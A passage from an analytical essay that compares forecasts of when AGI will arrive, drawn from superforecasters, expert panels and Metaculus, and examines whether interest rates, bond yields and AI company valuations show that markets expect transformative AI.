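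The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts may be more optimistic about technology in general, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on hydrogen. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which favours trend-based forecasts, at least over two or three years.

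People can expect the same test scores and disagree about what those scores mean for AGI, so forecasters who underestimated the scores have not necessarily underestimated AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted that year's results about as well as those who expected it later. The tournament's results are therefore a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' view of AI research, but a weaker reason to reject their date for AGI.

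80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that every group of forecasters it reviewed had moved its dates earlier in recent years. Forecasters who had already fully accounted for the evidence would be as likely to move their dates later as earlier. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that the forecasters had reacted too slowly, though ChatGPT alone may explain several of these revisions.

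### Forecasting groups

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with excellent records, a few of whom are superforecasters. In September 2022, eleven members estimated the chance of AGI within 20 years, using the Future Fund's definition. Their combined estimate was 32%, and individual estimates ranged from 10% to 70% (Samotsvety, 2022). The group has links to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The estimate from five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining Samotsvety was 26%, so selection from that movement explains some of the difference from other forecasters, but probably not most of it.

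Four months later, eight members gave 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050 (Samotsvety, 2023). A straight line between those forecasts gives 52% by 2043, and a curve that a commenter fitted under *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* gives 51%. The group attributed the rise to further thought and time spent with the latest AI, but it had also changed its definition of AGI. AGI now meant a system that could pass as human in conversation with judges who were trying to expose it, competing against well-informed people who could consult experts. Such a system might be too expensive to replace workers, and it wouldn't need to do physical work. But an AI might also transform the economy before it could pass this test.

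In May 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the probability of AGI at 12% by 1 January 2043 (the contest's exact date), 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that these are median forecasts from superforecasters working with the company, taken after they had challenged each other on a shared platform, and that Open Philanthropy paid for the project. The 12% is near the bottom of the contest judges' range of 10% to 45%.

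But the 40% by 2070 is three times what the tournament's superforecasters had said a few months earlier. The people and the question wording differed, and ChatGPT came out while the earlier survey was still under way. Forecasters with good records on other questions evidently still disagree about AGI. Those records also come mostly from questions that could be settled within about a year, as Samotsvety acknowledges about its own.

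### The latest panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about once a month. The 277 experts in *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes, so most of them don't build AI.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the human cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Together, these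 figures imply about a 27% chance by 2043. The definition is considerably easier to meet than the contest's, since it leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost $125 an hour when it replaces a worker who costs $25 an hour.

The same experts gave AI an average 35% chance of being at least as important as agriculture by 2040. That would count as transformative AI, but many of them seem to imagine less than machines doing nearly all the world's work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 even if AI advances rapidly by 2030, and gave a one-in-ten chance that they would grow by 10% or more.

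LEAP's members also seem to have underestimated progress in software. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours on METR's measure. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

In February 2026, about 1,800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had a combined estimate of August 2032 for the first general AI. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives that month's odds as 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, so the figure for 2043 must be well above 50%. To count as general AI, the system has to pass a set of tests, including one of robotics, but it doesn't have to be cheap or able to do most jobs.

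Anyone can join Metaculus, and Samotsvety guessed in 2022 that fewer than a fifth of the site's AI forecasters had studied AI in any depth. The site's predicted date for a weaker kind of AGI had also shifted earlier by about 25 years since the beginning of 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

| Group | When | What has to exist | Chance by 2043 |
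|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, follow-up | Winter 2022–23 | AGI as the Future Fund defined it | About 6% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | May 2023 | AGI | 12% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 13% |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | AGI, according to Bostrom | 14% |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AI able to do desk jobs, at up to five times human cost | 27% |
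| Tournament experts | October 2022 | AGI, according to Bostrom | 31% |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | AGI as the Future Fund defined it | 32% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines able to do every task, if nothing disrupts science | 42% |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI that passes as human under expert questioning | 52% |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AI that passes a set of tests | Over 50% |

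Only the Good Judgment figure and Samotsvety's 32% are direct forecasts for 2043 or a date close to it. The others depend on linear interpolation between widely separated years, or on an assumption about how a forecast's probability is distributed after its median. None of the definitions clearly requires AI to be used throughout the economy, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do.

### Should a pooled forecast move further from 50%?

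Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued for lower odds by *extremizing*, or averaging several forecasts and then pushing the result away from 50%. For example, 25% might become 10%, and 75% might become 90%. The idea is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and is therefore more cautious than someone who knew all of it.

Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that lowers the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. Their average is 25%, but someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds and get 1 to 27, or 3.6%. Extremizing therefore brings the average closer to the right answer. If all three had found the same piece of evidence, 25% would be right and extremizing would make it worse.

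People who forecast AGI share much of their evidence. The contest's judges all worked for the same funder, and most of Samotsvety's members had read the same report by Carlsmith. By this reasoning, five forecasts of 25% would combine to 0.4% only if the forecasters had all started at 50% and had no evidence in common.

The direction of extremizing also depends on where the forecasters started. Davidson's method, which ignores almost everything specific about AI, gives about 9% by 2043. If three forecasters start there and each finds a different reason to go up to 25%, combining their evidence gives 79%. Extremizing should therefore move a forecast away from the shared starting point, which is likely to be well below 50% for a technology nobody has built yet. On those assumptions, most of the forecasts in the table should go up.

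There is little reason to adjust the forecasts from Samotsvety's members and Good Judgment's superforecasters much up or down. Each group discussed the question before its members gave their final numbers, so each person's forecast already included much of what the others knew.

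## Do financial markets expect transformative AI?

Investors who lend money for thirty years can lose far more from a wrong forecast than most people who answer surveys about AGI, so the interest they demand may reveal what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH*, which won a first prize in Open Philanthropy's contest. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect all public information. Long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) were low in January 2023, and the essay inferred that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

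### Why expecting AI should raise interest rates

People save partly to have money when they will need it more. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and may even want to borrow. If many people think this way, there are fewer lenders and more borrowers, so real rates rise. Economists usually write this as:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (including the chance of dying), g is expected growth, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to large swings. Chow and colleagues use 1% for ρ and 1 for σ. The real rate is then 3% (1% + 2%) with ordinary growth of 2% a year, and 31% with explosive growth of 30%.

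When σ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. A person whose spending will grow by 30% over the next year therefore wants about $1.30 next year in return for a dollar today, plus a cent to compensate for having to wait.

Expecting extinction has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out within a year, and that incomes otherwise stay the same. Someone who borrows $10 has an even chance of never repaying it, so borrowing remains attractive until the real rate reaches 100%.

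### What different forecasts imply

The essay also includes a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. Without any prospect of transformative AI, the model predicts a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. Different forecasts raise it by these amounts:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
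|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have put it at 9.3%. No real rate in the essay's data had exceeded 5%. If the model is even roughly right, investors did not expect transformative AI within ten years.

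The model is much less informative about 2043. Without AI, it already predicts a rate 1.2 points above the actual one, and a 20% chance of AI by 2043 raises the prediction by only 1.1 points. This error makes it hard to tell whether investors gave AI a 20% chance or no chance. Chow and colleagues reply that the model leaves out things that lower rates, such as saving for bad times, and that the difference between forecasts matters more than the level. But to use that difference, someone would have to know what the rate would be if nobody expected AI, which nobody can observe.

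### Do real rates follow growth?

The theory works only if interest rates respond to expected growth. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with later economic growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. On that pattern, the American 10-year rate at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade.

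These observations overlap heavily, and the four economies tend to grow together, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated observations would. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), adds professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries and uses patents to isolate changes in expected growth. It also finds that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. This is good evidence for ordinary changes in growth, but applying it to growth of 30% a year requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

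The evidence on how expecting extinction would affect interest rates is more indirect. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Individuals seem to invest less when they expect to die sooner, but Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of how interest rates respond to a threat to everyone. A disaster that people expect to survive could even lower rates, because they would save to prepare for it.

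### Share prices and the value of Anthropic

An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* makes a similar argument. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a 30-year real interest rate of 1.6% in May 2023 and share prices that mostly looked normal to them. Nvidia's shares traded at 173 times its annual earnings, which they thought might be weak evidence for AGI. But they called the public-market evidence against AGI by 2043 "weak" because investors had been poor at predicting the effects of computers, the internet and mobile phones.

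Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, because fast growth raises future profits but also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. At a real interest rate of 3%, $100 of profit in ten years is worth $74 now, while at 31% it is worth less than $7. But ten years of 30% annual growth would leave the economy about 11 times larger than ten years of 2% growth, which almost exactly cancels the effect of the higher rate. A company that kept its share of the economy would therefore be worth about the same in either case. The prospect of extinction would only lower share prices.

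Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put more weight on Anthropic, which had reportedly raised money at a valuation of about $4 billion in early 2023. They supposed that transformative AGI would be worth $100 trillion a year and that Anthropic had a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of that for ten years. That would make the company worth $10 trillion, about 2,500 times its valuation.

But the $10 trillion figure applies only if transformative AGI arrives. Multiplying it by the paper's 0.4% probability gives $40 billion, and discounting that by 12% a year for twenty years leaves about $4 billion, almost exactly Anthropic's actual valuation. If Anthropic's chance of capturing a tenth of the value were 1% instead of 10%, a $4 billion valuation would be consistent with a 4% chance of AGI. The valuation depends on both the probability of AGI and the probability that one company profits from it, so it can't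 establish either one alone.

Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, but a higher valuation is just as ambiguous. On the original assumptions and before discounting, a valuation of $1 trillion would imply a 10% chance of transformative AGI. But investors might also pay that much for a company they expect to sell a lot of programming software and never build AGI.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also pointed out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $115 billion in cash in 2023 but was not hiring many more AI researchers. They took this as a sign that its managers did not expect AGI by 2043. By the same reasoning, Alphabet's heavy spending on data centres in 2026 is evidence that its managers now think AGI by then is more likely.

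### Would investors correct a wrong price?

Many of the essay's readers doubted that investors had considered the question. One commenter argued that prices can reflect only what traders have thought about, and that hardly any trader has a probability for transformative AI in mind. Others replied that a mistake this large would be too profitable to ignore. Chow and colleagues estimated that if real interest rates were three percentage points too low, correcting them would change the value of US government bonds by at least $1 trillion.

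The commenters also argued about the early weeks of COVID-19. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum warned about the virus on 26 January 2020, but American shares only began to crash on 20 February. One commenter defended investors by noting that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases. On that account, investors reacted quickly once they could see the virus spreading. If they treat AI the same way, long-term rates will stay low until AI's effects on growth are obvious, so low rates today are weak evidence about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2043.

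A different objection is that investors have little to gain from betting on AI. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that a bet on early AGI ties up an investor's money until the investor is dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, the essay's appendix on shares, said that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%.

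The essay answers that investors don't have to wait for AGI to profit, because interest rates would rise as soon as other investors came to expect it. Higher rates reduce the value of existing bonds. If real rates rose three percentage points, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would gain. Christiano, the critic of the ten-step forecast, has written that he made a similar bet against 30-year government bonds.

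Bond prices are better evidence about AGI arriving in the next few years than in the early 2040s. An investor who expects AGI in 2040, and thinks others will notice in 2037, would have to fund the bet for more than a decade and survive any temporary losses along the way.

### How bonds respond to AI news

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether bond investors pay attention to AI. It examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If investors were ignoring AI, yields should have moved no differently around those dates than around random ones.

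Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier or later afterward. The fall was statistically significant only for the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier.

This supports the view that investors pay attention to AI, but yields moved in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. In the simplest economic model, the change in yields would mean that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and all 30 together by about 1.5 points. It would be strange for good news about AI to lower investors' growth expectations that much. The finding is also somewhat fragile. More than half of the releases came in 2025, when their effects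 overlapped, and after correcting for the number of tests, the overall result was statistically significant over windows of three weeks either side of a release but not over six.

One explanation is that AI will make some people much richer and others poorer. Workers who fear for their wages may save more in safe bonds, which lowers yields even if the economy grows faster. Maresca (2025) found that expectations of transformative AI would push rates up well before any breakthrough, as households raced to accumulate wealth. But Blockworks reports that in a later paper, Maresca describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

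Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against an American default, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. That would fit the first explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

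Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. If AI leads to valuable new products, such as drugs that add decades to life, people might save more now to buy them later. Rates could then stay low even if investors expected AI to transform the economy.

### Rates and AI shares in 2026

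Long-term real rates have risen a great deal since the contest. The 30-year rate was as low as -0.44% in November 2021 (Multpl, *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, 2026). By mid-July 2026 it had reached 3.05%, the highest since the government resumed issuing 30-year inflation-linked bonds in 2010 (Real Investment Advice, *Three percent real TIPS yields*, 2026). It was about 2.95% in late September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The 10-year rate was 2.95% in early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

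In the essay's model, the probability of transformative AI by 2043 implied by a 30-year rate of 2.95% depends on what the rate is compared with. The rate is about 1.35 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022, and if AI caused the whole rise, investors now put the probability at a little over 20%. But the rate is only 0.15 points above the model's prediction for a world without transformative AI, which implies a probability of about 3%.

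AI probably did not cause most of the rise in real interest rates. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes it to inflation from the war in Iran and heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) also reports that rates jumped after new American tariffs and the start of the war. Some of the corporate borrowing pays for data centres, so AI may be raising rates even if lenders expect only ordinary profits from it.

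AI shares fell sharply that autumn, and real rates rose during part of the fall. The 10-year real rate went from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%* (2026). That increase lowers the present value of a profit due in ten years by only about 3%, so investors had probably also become less hopeful about AI companies' profits. They might have expected slower technical progress, which would be a reason to lower the odds of transformative AI by 2043. But they might equally have expected tougher competition or a poor return on data centres, neither of which would prevent it.

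Interest rates also measure something different from what the contest asked about, because they depend on when people expect AI to change their incomes or threaten their lives. AGI that existed in 2043 but took another twenty years to spread would hardly affect a 30-year rate today. Rates are therefore better suited to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's strict definition, which requires AI to be at work throughout the economy. But in the essay's model, a 0.4% chance by 2043 would raise the rate by only about 0.02 percentage points, far too little to detect among the effects of wars and government borrowing.
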